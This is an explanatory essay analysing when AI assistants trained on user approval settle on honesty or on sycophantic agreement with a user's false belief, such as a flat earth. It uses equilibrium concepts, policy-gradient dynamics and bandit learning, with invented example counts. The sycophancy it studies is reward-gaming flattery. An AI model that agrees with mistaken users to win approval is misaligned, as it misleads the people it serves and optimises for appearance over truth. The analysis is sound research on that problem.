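# Whether honesty is a stable outcome for learning agents rewarded by user approval

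## A mistaken user, two possible answers and a reward for approval

A user writes to an AI assistant: "I think the earth is flat, right?" The assistant has the correct information, and it can either agree or tell the user that the earth is round. The user then marks the answer as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and training makes answers marked satisfactory more frequent. After many such exchanges, the assistant may routinely correct users, routinely agree with them, or still switch between the two. The outcome depends on how often users approve of each answer and on what the assistant can learn from their approval.

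Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the flat-earth exchange as an example in *Epistemic Traps*. They claim that an agent that treats honesty and agreement as opposites is sure to become honest only if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. At any other approval rates, they argue, agreement with mistaken users can persist, even if users approve of corrections more often than agreement. This is a theorem about a very small model, and much of the result comes from how its terms are defined.

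### Learning from approval

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated weather reporter in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its policy fixes an answer for every combination of weather report and question. Its developers set the reward at 1 when the answer matches the measurement in the report and at 0 otherwise.

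The flat-earth assistant differs from the weather reporter in who scores its answers. Its reward is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, as judged by a user, a paid rater, or a reward model (a second model that developers train on human judgments to score answers in people's place). The general technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train AI assistants. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) warned that it may also encourage answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, a behaviour known as sycophancy.

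That description has become a popular definition, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), but researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition that requires no factual error. Under this definition, a model is sycophantic if it affirms a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image at the expense of independent judgment or appropriate correction. Agreement can also be appropriate. The test set in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) records whether each user's claim is valid, so that a grader can separate deserved agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting.

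The two-answer setting defines sycophancy narrowly. A sycophantic answer, S, agrees with a user's false belief although the agent has the correct information. An honest answer, H, states what the agent takes to be true, which here means correcting the user. The setting excludes flattery about a poem and agreement from an agent that is itself mistaken. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a similar restriction to real models. It keeps only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options change places, then counts how many answers flip once a user states a wrong opinion.

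Let p_S be the probability that a user approves of a sycophantic answer, and p_H the probability that a user approves of an honest one. Since approval is worth 1 and disapproval 0, the average reward for each kind of answer is its approval probability. Let q be the share of the agent's answers that are sycophantic, so that an agent with q = 1 always agrees with the user and one with q = 0 always corrects the user. The agent's average reward is then q·p_S + (1 − q)·p_H.

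Anyone with a log of exchanges can estimate all three. The counts below are invented.

| Answer | Times given | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the mistaken user (S) | 120 | 84 | 0.70 |
| Corrects the mistaken user (H) | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 200 | 132 | 0.66 |

Here q is 120/200, or 0.6, and the estimates of p_S and p_H are 0.70 and 0.60. These estimates come from separate rows, so they need not add up to 1. Both rise if users are easily pleased and fall if users dislike everything. A company that tracked only satisfaction would see the overall figure of 0.66, which is compatible with very different values in the two rows above it. The gap between the two estimates is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.07, so 200 exchanges leave real doubt about which answer these users like better. If the assistant had agreed every time, the second row would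 be empty and p_H could not be estimated.

In Xu and colleagues' equations, the user judges a single answer, though they call the user's mark a preference label, which might suggest a choice between two answers. They also let both probabilities vary from prompt to prompt, which seems right because people who readily accept a corrected date may not accept correction on the shape of the earth.

### Honesty and truthfulness

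Honesty means saying what one believes, while truthfulness means saying what is true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who must rule on offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen get a call wrong and the referee repeats it, the ruling is untruthful but still honest, because it reports the referee's best guess. Conversely, an assistant that believed the earth was flat but told a user it was round in order to please them would be dishonest, and truthful only by accident.

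*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three properties. A system is honest if it believes everything it states, undeluded if everything it believes is true, and truthful if everything it states is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, similarly compares a model's statements with its beliefs and, separately, its beliefs with the facts.

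In the flat-earth exchange, the agent is assumed to have the correct information, so it is undeluded. Only two answers are available, one true and one false, so the honest answer is the true one. Xu and colleagues build this into their definition by describing the honest action as a truthful correction. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the environment, a sufficiently capable agent is honest exactly when it is truthful, provided its observations are enough to identify the truth.

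The assumption removes two difficulties that are serious outside the model. First, honesty can be hard to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Second, training might change the agent's belief rather than its statement. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion, in which a system rewarded both for honesty and for a falsehood can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. This cannot happen in the two-answer setting, because training changes what the agent expects users to approve of but not its information about the earth.

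Rewarding approval would also reward honesty if the judge were always right. Friedl and colleagues show that an agent rewarded for being correct does best by reporting its best guess, provided the check is infallible. Random errors by the judge may preserve that incentive, but errors that the agent can learn to predict may destroy it. When a user opens with "I think the earth is flat", for example, the agent can predict how the user will misjudge its answer.

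### What "stable" can mean

Economists mostly use the word equilibrium for several players who respond to one another. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best given what the others do. The word may seem odd for the two-answer setting, which has one learner and a population of users whose approval probabilities are fixed. With a single agent, a Nash equilibrium just means that an agent with correct beliefs about p_S and p_H picks the answer more likely to be approved.

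Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain why a lone learner can need the concept anyway. Their agents may have a misspecified model, meaning that the hypotheses they can entertain do not include the true relation between actions and consequences. In one example, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, so a better one tends to follow a bad one whatever she says, but she credits the change to her praise or criticism. If she criticises only below-average performances, the next scores are higher by about 0.8 of a standard deviation on average (assuming normally distributed scores), and criticism looks effective. If she criticised everybody, the average change would be zero and criticism would look useless. Her conclusion depends on whom she criticises, and more data of the same kind will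 not correct it.

A single learner is therefore in equilibrium when its behaviour and beliefs match. If an agent always agrees, and agreeing is still a best choice under the hypothesis that best fits the approvals it collects, then always agreeing is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When the agent's hypotheses include the true one and its data identify it, Berk–Nash and Nash equilibrium coincide.

To call honesty a stable outcome can then mean four different things.

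The claim that honesty is stable can mean that honesty is best, in the sense that corrections earn more approval than agreement (p_H > p_S). This is a fact about the users and involves no learning. It concerns only reward and doesn't show whether the correction leaves the user better off.

Calling honesty stable can mean that it is an equilibrium: an agent that always corrects the user receives enough approval to keep correcting. If the agent's model is misspecified, an equilibrium may not be the behavior that earns the most approval. Xu and colleagues prove that when users approve of each answer more than half the time, the agent they study has two equilibria, always agreeing and always correcting, regardless of which earns more.

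A stronger claim is that honesty is the only equilibrium, which means that agreeing with the mistaken user is not one. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. If honesty is the only one, an agent that settles must settle on honesty, but uniqueness alone does not guarantee that the agent settles.

Finally, it can mean that learning returns to honesty after a disturbance. If a chance run of approvals for agreement lifts q from 0 to 0.1, for example, further learning brings it back down. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, study the same issue in schools and workplaces, where evaluators hold a fixed, wrong opinion of someone's ability and must learn how much that person's effort achieves. When the evaluators rate the ability too highly, several equilibria can exist, and stable ones alternate with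 unstable ones. Beliefs near a stable equilibrium move towards it, and beliefs near an unstable one move away. As evidence accumulates, learning ends at each stable equilibrium with some positive probability and at an unstable one with probability zero, even though both satisfy the definition of an equilibrium. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the candidates further by proving that the limits of learning must meet a stricter condition than the Berk–Nash one.

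Xu and colleagues describe any equilibrium action as a stable steady state, but their definition doesn't require the action to survive a disturbance, and in one of their own borderline cases it doesn't. Suppose users approve of agreement exactly half the time and of corrections 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees gets approval in half of its exchanges. If it assumes that corrections succeed exactly as often as agreement fails, it expects the same approval rate from correcting and has no reason to change, so agreement is an equilibrium. But once the agent's record includes even a small share of corrections, the best-fitting hypothesis predicts more approval for correcting than for agreeing, and learning leads the agent permanently away from agreement.

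### The square of approval probabilities

Every possible pair of p_S and p_H is a point in a square, with p_S running from 0 at the left to 1 at the right and p_H from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each point represents one group of users with one kind of mistaken belief. Users who approve of an answer only when it is true are at the top left, and users who approve only when it agrees with them are at the bottom right. Users who approve of everything are at the top right, and those who approve of nothing are at the bottom left.

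A vertical and a horizontal line, each at one half, divide the square into quarters. In the top-left quarter, users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. This is where Xu and colleagues' condition for guaranteed honesty holds. Users approve of each answer more than half the time in the top-right quarter and less than half the time in the bottom-left. In the bottom-right quarter, they approve of agreement more than half the time and of corrections less than half the time.

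Both answers earn the same along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and corrections earn more everywhere above it. The top-left quarter lies entirely above the diagonal and makes up half of that region. The other half is two triangles, one in the top-right quarter and one in the bottom-left, where honesty is best but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The invented counts in the table give the point (0.70, 0.60), which is in the top-right quarter, a little below the diagonal. With errors of that size, the true point could easily be above it.

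The areas don't show where real users fall. Anthropic found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, but this is evidence about which side of the diagonal users fall on, not which side of the half-way lines.

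## When the agent learns separately what each answer earns

For an agent with correct beliefs about both approval probabilities, the unique Nash equilibrium is always correcting when p_H > p_S and always agreeing when p_S > p_H. If the two are equal, every value of q earns the same. Xu and colleagues prove this as a benchmark, which does not depend on the number 0.5.

Honesty is now the unique equilibrium whenever users approve of corrections more often than agreements. In the square of approval probabilities, this is the whole region above the diagonal, which is now the only border. Suppose some users are hard to please and approve of 30% of corrections and 20% of agreements. An agent with correct beliefs corrects them, even though they disapprove of 70% of corrections. If other users approve of 80% of corrections and 90% of agreements, the same agent agrees with them.

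The theorem assumes correct beliefs and doesn't explain how an agent would acquire them. Some learning methods adjust q directly, so they need no beliefs about approval.

### Policy gradients and the replicator equation

Policy-gradient methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, change the agent's policy in whatever direction raises its average reward. In the two-answer setting, the policy consists of a score for each answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the difference between the scores. If z is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, then the probability of agreeing is q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is one half at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows.

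The average reward is R = q·p_S + (1 − q)·p_H, so its gradient with respect to q is p_S − p_H, whatever the value of q. Following the gradient therefore lowers q when p_H > p_S and raises it when p_S > p_H, which is the same condition as in the benchmark.

The speed of the change depends on the method. A useful reference point is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which each strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its current size and to the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. For agreement this gives:

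dq/dt = q(p_S − R)

p_S − R = p_S − q·p_S − (1 − q)·p_H = (1 − q)(p_S − p_H)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(p_S − p_H)

This is the path of the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows in a short derivation that each score rises under this method at a rate equal to its reward. The difference z therefore changes at the constant rate p_S − p_H. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, which gives the replicator equation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form, in the continuous-time limit, for a version of proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method.

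Ordinary softmax policy gradient differs only in scaling the change in each score by the current probability of that action, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out. For two answers, the equation becomes dq/dt = 2q²(1 − q)²(p_S − p_H). The sign is the same, so q moves toward the same value, but it can take far longer to get there. The table shows how long q takes to fall to one half under each equation, assuming p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.8.

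| Starting q | Natural gradient (replicator) | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 270 |
| 0.999 | 35 | 2,530 |

Change is slow near q = 1 because corrections are rare and their share grows in proportion to its size. It is slow near q = 0 because little agreement is left to remove. The ordinary gradient applies this slowing factor twice, so it changes q even more slowly near both ends. At exactly q = 1, both equations give a rate of zero even if corrections earn more. In that case the resting point is unstable, because learning moves q away from 1 if it starts even slightly below it. A softmax with finite scores always keeps q below 1.

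Hennes and colleagues illustrated the delay with the game of matching pennies. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so a learner that is rewarded for matching has to switch, and softmax policy gradient was slow to do so. When the researchers added a third option that always loses, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the shortfall of Hedge, a discrete-time relative of the replicator equation, stayed constant. An assistant trained to agree almost every time would presumably be just as slow to adjust if its users became more receptive to correction.

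### Learning from one sampled answer at a time

These equations average over both answers, but an agent in training gives one answer and sees only whether the user approves of it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, and call each option an arm.

With ordinary policy gradient and a learning rate η, an approved agreement raises z by 2η(1 − q) and an approved correction lowers it by 2ηq. Disapproval earns a reward of 0, so it leaves z unchanged. On average, z changes by 2ηq(1 − q)(p_S − p_H), which matches the ordinary gradient equation. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that when two arms have unequal value, this procedure converges to the better one with probability 1 at any constant learning rate.

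A chance run of approved agreements early on makes corrections rarer but does not prevent that result. Each further agreement moves z by less, because the factor 1 − q is shrinking. Even if the agent agreed every time, the probability of a correction would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the exchanges. The sum of 1/t has no upper limit, so corrections are certain to recur.

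The natural gradient loses this protection when it works from samples. It divides the reward by the probability of the answer given, so an approved agreement raises z by η/q, which is never less than η. If η = 0.5 and the agent starts from even odds, then after fifty approvals for agreement in a row, the chance that the next answer is a correction is about 2% under the ordinary gradient and less than one in ten billion under the natural gradient. When the probability of a correction shrinks that fast from one answer to the next, the sum of these probabilities is finite, and there is a positive probability that the agent never corrects anyone again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines a "committal rate" for how quickly a method locks onto an action it keeps sampling, and proves that this rate must be small for poor actions if the method is to be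 certain to find the best one. The replicator equation therefore describes the method's average course, but an unlucky run can settle on the worse of two answers.

A similar failure can come from the baseline, a reference value that many methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that, with two arms and some methods, the choice of baseline affects whether learning ends at the worse arm. It also proves that ordinary policy gradient reaches the better arm whatever the baseline.

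Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. The usual measure is regret, here the number of approvals lost compared with always giving the better answer. For two arms, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the learning rate, proportional to the gap between the arms. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of exchanges if the learning rate is below this threshold, but can grow as a power of that number if it is above. Trainers do not know the gap in advance, and the smaller it is, the smaller the learning rate must be to stay below the threshold.

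The problem is also easier with only two arms. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) constructed a problem with two nearly equal good arms and many clearly worse ones. While the bad arms drop out, policy gradient in effect settles on one of the good arms at random, and it then needs a very long time to reverse a wrong choice. Avoiding this requires a learning rate on the order of the gap squared. For a gap of 0.2, that means roughly 0.04 instead of 0.2, up to constants. Lattimore used a continuous-time approximation that he believes is accurate but has not proved to be. A real assistant has many possible answers to a flat-earth question, some of them evasive or half-correct. If agreement and correction earn similar approval and the rest earn little, its situation resembles this construction.

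### An answer the agent never gives

An agent that does hold beliefs can fail more simply. Suppose it keeps separate estimates of how often users approve of agreement and of correction, and always gives the answer with the higher estimate. Users approve of agreement with probability 0.6 and of correction with probability 0.8, but the agent's estimate for correction is 0.5.

The agent expects 0.6 from agreeing and 0.5 from correcting, so it agrees. Users approve about 60% of its answers, as it predicted. Its estimate for agreeing becomes very precise, while its estimate for correcting stays at 0.5 because it never corrects anyone and so gets no new evidence. Over 1,000 exchanges, it gets about 200 fewer approvals than it would have by correcting, even though none of the predictions it tested turned out wrong.

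An agent with no prejudice against honesty can still start with a belief of 0.5, because that is the average of a uniform prior, which treats every value of p_H between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the agent starts with uniform priors for both answers, breaks ties in favour of agreeing and considers only the next approval. It will keep agreeing as long as agreeing has earned at least as many approvals as disapprovals. If users approve of agreement with probability 0.6, the chance that disapprovals ever outnumber approvals is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. In the remaining third of cases the agent never tries a correction, although corrections would have earned more.

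Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly a hypothesis fits by comparing its predictions with the true probabilities, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. For an agent that always agrees, correction has a weight of zero, so every hypothesis with p_S = 0.6 fits perfectly, whatever its value for p_H. The agent may keep any of these hypotheses, and agreement remains a best choice as long as the agent's expected value for p_H is no higher than 0.6.

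Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent acts optimally given its beliefs, which are right about the actions it takes but may be wrong about the others. Its model is not misspecified here, since its hypotheses include the true pair (0.6, 0.8). Xu and colleagues state their benchmark for an agent without misspecification, but their proof relies on the stronger assumption that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities.

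Esponda and Pouzo call a problem weakly identified if all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions the agent takes, and strongly identified if they make the same predictions about every available action. If the agent's model is correctly specified, any Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the problem is also strongly identified given the agent's equilibrium behaviour, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium as well. For an agent that always agrees, the problem is only weakly identified, so the second result doesn't apply. At any q strictly between 0 and 1, the agent gets data on both answers, and the only best-fitting hypothesis is the true one. An agent that believes the true hypothesis will stop agreeing when p_H > p_S.

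### What exploration repairs

The obvious remedy is to try the neglected answer. In the example, the agent expects a correction to earn 0.1 fewer approvals than agreeing would, so trying one makes sense only if the information may be useful later. Suppose the agent has a uniform prior for p_H and already knows that p_S is 0.6. It gives a correction a one-half chance of approval, and an approval would raise its estimate of p_H to two thirds. If it keeps correcting after an approval and otherwise returns to agreeing, its expected gain is about 0.033 approvals in each later exchange. The trial is worthwhile if more than three exchanges follow it.

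But an agent that follows this plan will abandon correction after one disapproval, which happens 20% of the time when p_H is 0.8. More trials reduce the risk, but as long as the agent expects them to earn less approval than the alternative, it may have good reason to stop before the risk is gone. Esponda and Pouzo trace this point to a literature on bandits that includes Michael Rothschild's 1974 study of the two-armed bandit, in which the arms are prices a seller can charge. An agent in these models may experiment optimally and still end with wrong beliefs.

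The agent avoids this problem if it never stops exploring. Suppose it corrects the user in 5% of exchanges regardless of its estimates. Over 1,000 exchanges, it makes about 50 corrections. If the true p_H is 0.8, users approve of about 40 of them, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, small enough to distinguish it fairly clearly from 0.6. After the agent switches to honesty, it loses an average of 0.01 approvals per exchange if it keeps giving the other answer 5% of the time. It can avoid most of that loss by exploring less and less often, provided the exploration probabilities still sum to infinity.

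Training in batches raises the same issue. If q is 0.99, a batch of 64 answers contains no correction 53% of the time, and if q is 0.999, 94% of the time. Suppose that all 64 answers agree with the user and 40 receive approval. The probability of getting 40 approvals depends only on p_S, so the batch gives no information about p_H. A policy-gradient update without a baseline still raises q, because each approved agreement increases z. If the trainer subtracts the batch's average reward, these contributions cancel and the update leaves q unchanged.

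A larger batch helps only if it includes a correction. At q = 0.999, a batch needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. Trainers can instead deliberately request some honest answers, or penalise departures from a starting model that already gives some honest answers.

Exploration supplies missing data, but it doesn't change what users approve of. Where p_S > p_H, it helps the agent discover that agreement earns more approval. It also may not correct an agent with a misspecified model. The instructor in Esponda and Pouzo's example both praises and criticises, and still draws the wrong conclusion.

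## When the agent treats honesty and agreement as opposites

More data don't help the instructor, because every hypothesis she considers is false. Xu and colleagues study an agent with the same kind of problem. It uses a single number, θ, rather than a separate estimate for each answer. It takes θ to be the probability that users approve of agreement, and 1 − θ to be the probability that they approve of correction. If it believes θ = 0.8, it expects approval for 80% of its agreements and 20% of its corrections. It can't believe that the figures are 80% and 60%, or 30% and 20%, because those pairs don't add up to 100%.

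### One number for two probabilities

Xu and colleagues think a trained agent has only a simplified picture of what people want. In their version, honesty and agreement are opposite ends of one scale, and the agent can't tell approval from accuracy. They call a hypothesis with θ above 0.5 a "sycophantic model" and one with θ below 0.5 an "honesty model".

The agent's belief would be correct if every user approved of exactly one of the two answers. A share θ of users would want to hear that they are right, and the rest would want the truth. This assumption leaves out easygoing users who would approve of both answers and irritable ones who would reject both.

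In the square of approval probabilities, the agent's hypotheses form the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where p_S + p_H = 1. If the true point is on that line, the model is correctly specified, and the benchmark condition for corrections to earn more than agreement, p_H > p_S, is equivalent to the stricter condition p_H > 0.5 > p_S. The two conditions can differ only when p_S + p_H is above or below 1, meaning that users are easier or harder to please overall than the agent's hypotheses allow.

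Xu and colleagues assume the agent's one-parameter model rather than derive it from how anyone trains an assistant, and they present it as a simple representative of many possible errors. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace wrong models to biases in how people form beliefs and to deliberate simplifications of an environment that is too complex to represent. Either could apply to Xu and colleagues' agent. Xu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that language models build internal models of the world, which they describe as compressions rather than accurate maps. This is a reason to expect some misspecification, but not this one in particular.

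### The belief that fits best

To work out which θ the agent ends up believing, we need a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the data. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a hypothesis puts that probability at θ. For each toss, divide the true probability of the result by the probability under the hypothesis and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average over many tosses:

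D(p‖θ) = p·log(p/θ) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − θ))

It is zero when θ = p and grows as θ moves away from p. Swapping the truth and the hypothesis changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. With natural logarithms, it is 0.51 for a fair coin and a hypothesis of 0.9, but 0.37 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a hypothesis of 0.5.

This measure determines where Bayesian learning leads. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's chapter, a coin is fair but the learner considers only four possibilities for the probability of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.14, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.51, so the learner becomes certain of 0.6. If 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, Bayes' rule already multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by about 790. Berk, the statistician whose name appears in "Berk–Nash", proved in 1966 that belief concentrates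 on the best-fitting hypotheses even if all of them are false. If two hypotheses fit equally well, such as 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin, belief can swing between them forever.

The assistant in effect has two coins, one for each answer, and its own behaviour determines how often it tosses each. The misfit of a hypothesis θ is therefore a weighted average:

q·D(p_S‖θ) + (1 − q)·D(p_H‖1 − θ)

Leaving out the terms that don't contain θ, this becomes

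−θ*·log θ − (1 − θ*)·log(1 − θ), where θ* = q·p_S + (1 − q)(1 − p_H)

Its slope, −θ*/θ + (1 − θ*)/(1 − θ), is zero only at θ = θ*. That is the only best-fitting belief, so the agent never has two hypotheses tied for best fit.

Under the agent's model, an approved agreement and a rejected correction each have probability θ, so they are equally good evidence that users want agreement. The agent can therefore get the same result more simply by adding up these two kinds of exchange and dividing by the total number of exchanges.

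In the invented log of 200 exchanges from the first section, users approved of 84 agreements and rejected 32 corrections. Those 116 exchanges out of 200 give a best-fitting θ of 0.58, so the agent predicts approval for 58% of agreements and 42% of corrections. The actual shares were 70% and 60%. Both predictions are too low because these users are easier to please than any of the agent's hypotheses allows.

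Now suppose the agent had given the same users 40 agreements and 160 corrections. At the same approval rates, they would have approved 28 agreements and rejected 64 corrections, which makes 92 out of 200, or 0.46. The agent would conclude that corrections are more popular. The users haven't changed, but the agent has reached the opposite conclusion because it gave a different mix of answers.

The agent's expected reward is θ* for agreeing and 1 − θ* for correcting. It therefore agrees if θ* is above 0.5, corrects if it is below 0.5, and is indifferent at exactly 0.5. The one-half in Xu and colleagues' condition comes from this comparison. It results from assuming that the two probabilities add up to 1, not from what users consider a satisfactory answer.

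Setting θ* equal to 0.5 and solving for q gives the share of agreement at which the agent is indifferent:

q* = (p_H − 0.5)/(p_S + p_H − 1)

For the invented users, q* is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The agent's best-fitting belief favours agreement if more than a third of its answers are agreements, and correction if fewer are. The value of q* lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when p_S and p_H are both above one half or both below it.

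### From behaviour to data to belief

The agent's behaviour determines its data, its data determine its belief, and its belief determines what it does next. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is behaviour that this loop leaves unchanged. Formally, it is a mix of answers and a belief such that every answer the agent gives is a best choice under the belief, and the belief puts weight only on hypotheses that best fit the data from that mix.

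If the agent always agrees, q = 1 and θ* = p_S, so agreeing is a best choice if p_S is at least 0.5. If it always corrects, q = 0 and θ* = 1 − p_H, so correcting is a best choice if p_H is at least 0.5. Always giving one answer is therefore an equilibrium exactly when users approve of that answer at least half the time, regardless of how often they approve of the other.

An agent that always agrees correctly estimates how often users approve of agreement, because θ* = p_S. It has no data on corrections. An agent with separate estimates could therefore believe anything about them, but this agent assumes the two approval rates sum to 1. If users approve of 70% of agreements, it concludes that they would approve of 30% of corrections.

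Equilibrium describes an agent whose behaviour has settled, which might never happen. Esponda and Pouzo (2025) therefore introduced a weaker concept in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is a best choice under some belief that best fits data from actions in the same set. An action is Berk–Nash rationalizable if it belongs to the largest such set. They proved that any action a learner takes infinitely often must be in that largest set, whether or not the learner's behaviour converges. If the set contains only one action, behaviour converges to it with probability 1.

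We can find the set by elimination. For every mix of the available answers, we find the best-fitting belief and the answers it would justify. We remove any answer that no mix justifies, then repeat the procedure using only mixes of the remaining answers. Repetition matters because removing an answer also removes the data it would have produced. The agent can then no longer learn beliefs that depended on those data, so another answer may lose its only justification. The process is short when there are only two answers.

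### Eliminating agreement

Take users who approve of 70% of corrections and 30% of agreements, so that p_H = 0.7 and p_S = 0.3. For any mix of answers,

θ* = 0.3q + (1 − 0.7)(1 − q) = 0.3

Whatever mix of agreeing and correcting the agent has used, it comes to expect approval for 30% of agreements and 70% of corrections. Agreeing is therefore never the best choice, so the first round removes it. In the second round the agent can only correct, so q = 0. The best-fitting belief is still 0.3, so correcting is still the best choice and is not removed. Correcting is the only rationalizable answer and the only equilibrium.

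This works even if the agent starts out strongly inclined to agree. Suppose its initial belief has the same weight as 50 past exchanges, 40 of which favoured agreement, so its initial estimate for agreement is 0.8. Each new exchange favours agreement with probability 0.3 and correction with probability 0.7. After about 75 new exchanges, the two tallies are level on average, at 62.5 each. From then on, the evidence increasingly favours correction.

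The one-parameter agent can come to believe that users like corrections without trying a single one, because it treats low approval for agreement as evidence for that belief. An agent with separate estimates would have to explore to find this out, and could otherwise go on agreeing with these users forever.

The agent's model is correct in the example with 0.7 and 0.3 because those numbers add up to 1. It is wrong if, say, p_H = 0.9 and p_S = 0.4. The best-fitting belief is then 0.1 + 0.3q, which ranges from 0.1 for an agent that always corrects to 0.4 for one that always agrees. The agent that always agrees expects 60% approval for corrections, but the true rate is 90%. The agent that always corrects expects 10% approval for agreement, but the true rate is 40%. Both underestimate approval for the answer they don't give, but they still rank the two answers correctly, so elimination again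 leaves only honesty.

The general proof relies on θ* being a weighted average of p_S and 1 − p_H, with weights q and 1 − q. If p_H > 0.5 > p_S, both are below one half, so every average of them is too. No mix of answers then justifies agreement, so the first round removes it. Correction survives because every mix justifies it, including the one in which the agent always corrects.

For the converse, suppose the condition fails. Either p_S is at least 0.5 or p_H is at most 0.5.

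If p_S is at least 0.5, an agent that always agrees has θ* = p_S, which justifies agreeing, so no round of elimination can remove agreement.

If p_S is below 0.5, then p_H must be at most 0.5. An agent that always corrects has θ* = 1 − p_H, which is at least 0.5 and so justifies agreeing. An agent that always agrees has θ* = p_S, which is below 0.5 and so justifies correcting. Each answer produces data that support the other, and neither answer can be removed.

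Agreement therefore survives whenever the condition fails, which means that honesty is the only rationalizable answer exactly when p_H > 0.5 > p_S.

### The four quarters

The same calculation classifies the rest of the square. The table compares the results with the answer that an agent with correct beliefs would always give.

| Quarter | Approval probabilities | Equilibrium answers | Rationalizable answers | Answer with correct beliefs |
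|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | p_H > 0.5 > p_S | H | H | H |
| Bottom right | p_S > 0.5 > p_H | S | S | S |
| Top right | both above 0.5 | S and H | S and H | whichever earns more |
| Bottom left | both below 0.5 | neither | S and H | whichever earns more |

The equilibrium column covers only agents that always give the same answer, as in Xu and colleagues. Esponda and Pouzo's definition also allows mixtures of the two answers. In the top-right and bottom-left quarters, the mixture q = q* is an equilibrium because it makes the agent indifferent between its two answers. "Neither" in the bottom-left quarter therefore doesn't mean that no equilibrium exists.

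Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter has an economic example of the same thing. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and mistakenly rules out the demand curve that would fit sales at both prices. Sales data from charging either price make the other look more profitable. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 10 with probability 1/36.

Honesty is guaranteed for the one-parameter agent on a quarter of the square, compared with half for an agent with correct beliefs. Xu and colleagues emphasise this loss and call the remaining three quarters the "at-risk" region. But the region where agreement is certain also shrinks from a half to a quarter. The wrong model makes both outcomes less certain, which sometimes favours honesty. An agent with correct beliefs would always agree with the invented users, who approve of 70% of agreements and 60% of corrections. The one-parameter agent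 can keep correcting them indefinitely if it starts with enough corrections.

On the boundaries between the quarters, at least one probability is exactly one half. If both are, the agent is always indifferent. If p_H = 0.5 and p_S is lower, only honesty is an equilibrium, but agreement is still rationalizable, because an agent that always corrects has no reason to prefer correcting. The same holds with the two answers swapped if p_S = 0.5 and p_H is lower. If one probability is exactly one half and the other is higher, both answers are equilibria, but any data on the more popular answer shift the agent's belief toward that answer.

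That last case shows that rationalizability is only an upper bound on what can persist. In the first section's example, with p_S = 0.5 and p_H = 0.8, an agent that has made some corrections learns to abandon agreement for good. Even a Bayesian agent that has always agreed will sooner or later get enough disapproval by chance to start correcting. It therefore ends up honest with probability 1, although agreement is rationalizable and an equilibrium. So the claim that honesty is certain only if p_H > 0.5 > p_S is exact for rationalizability, but slightly too strict for behaviour along this edge of the safe quarter.

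Approval can vary from prompt to prompt, so Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to a collection of prompts. They conclude that agreement remains rationalizable on every prompt outside the safe quarter. They apply the theorem to each prompt separately, which implies that the agent learns a separate θ for each. An agent that used one θ for all prompts would learn an average, and popular corrections on one subject could make it honest on another.

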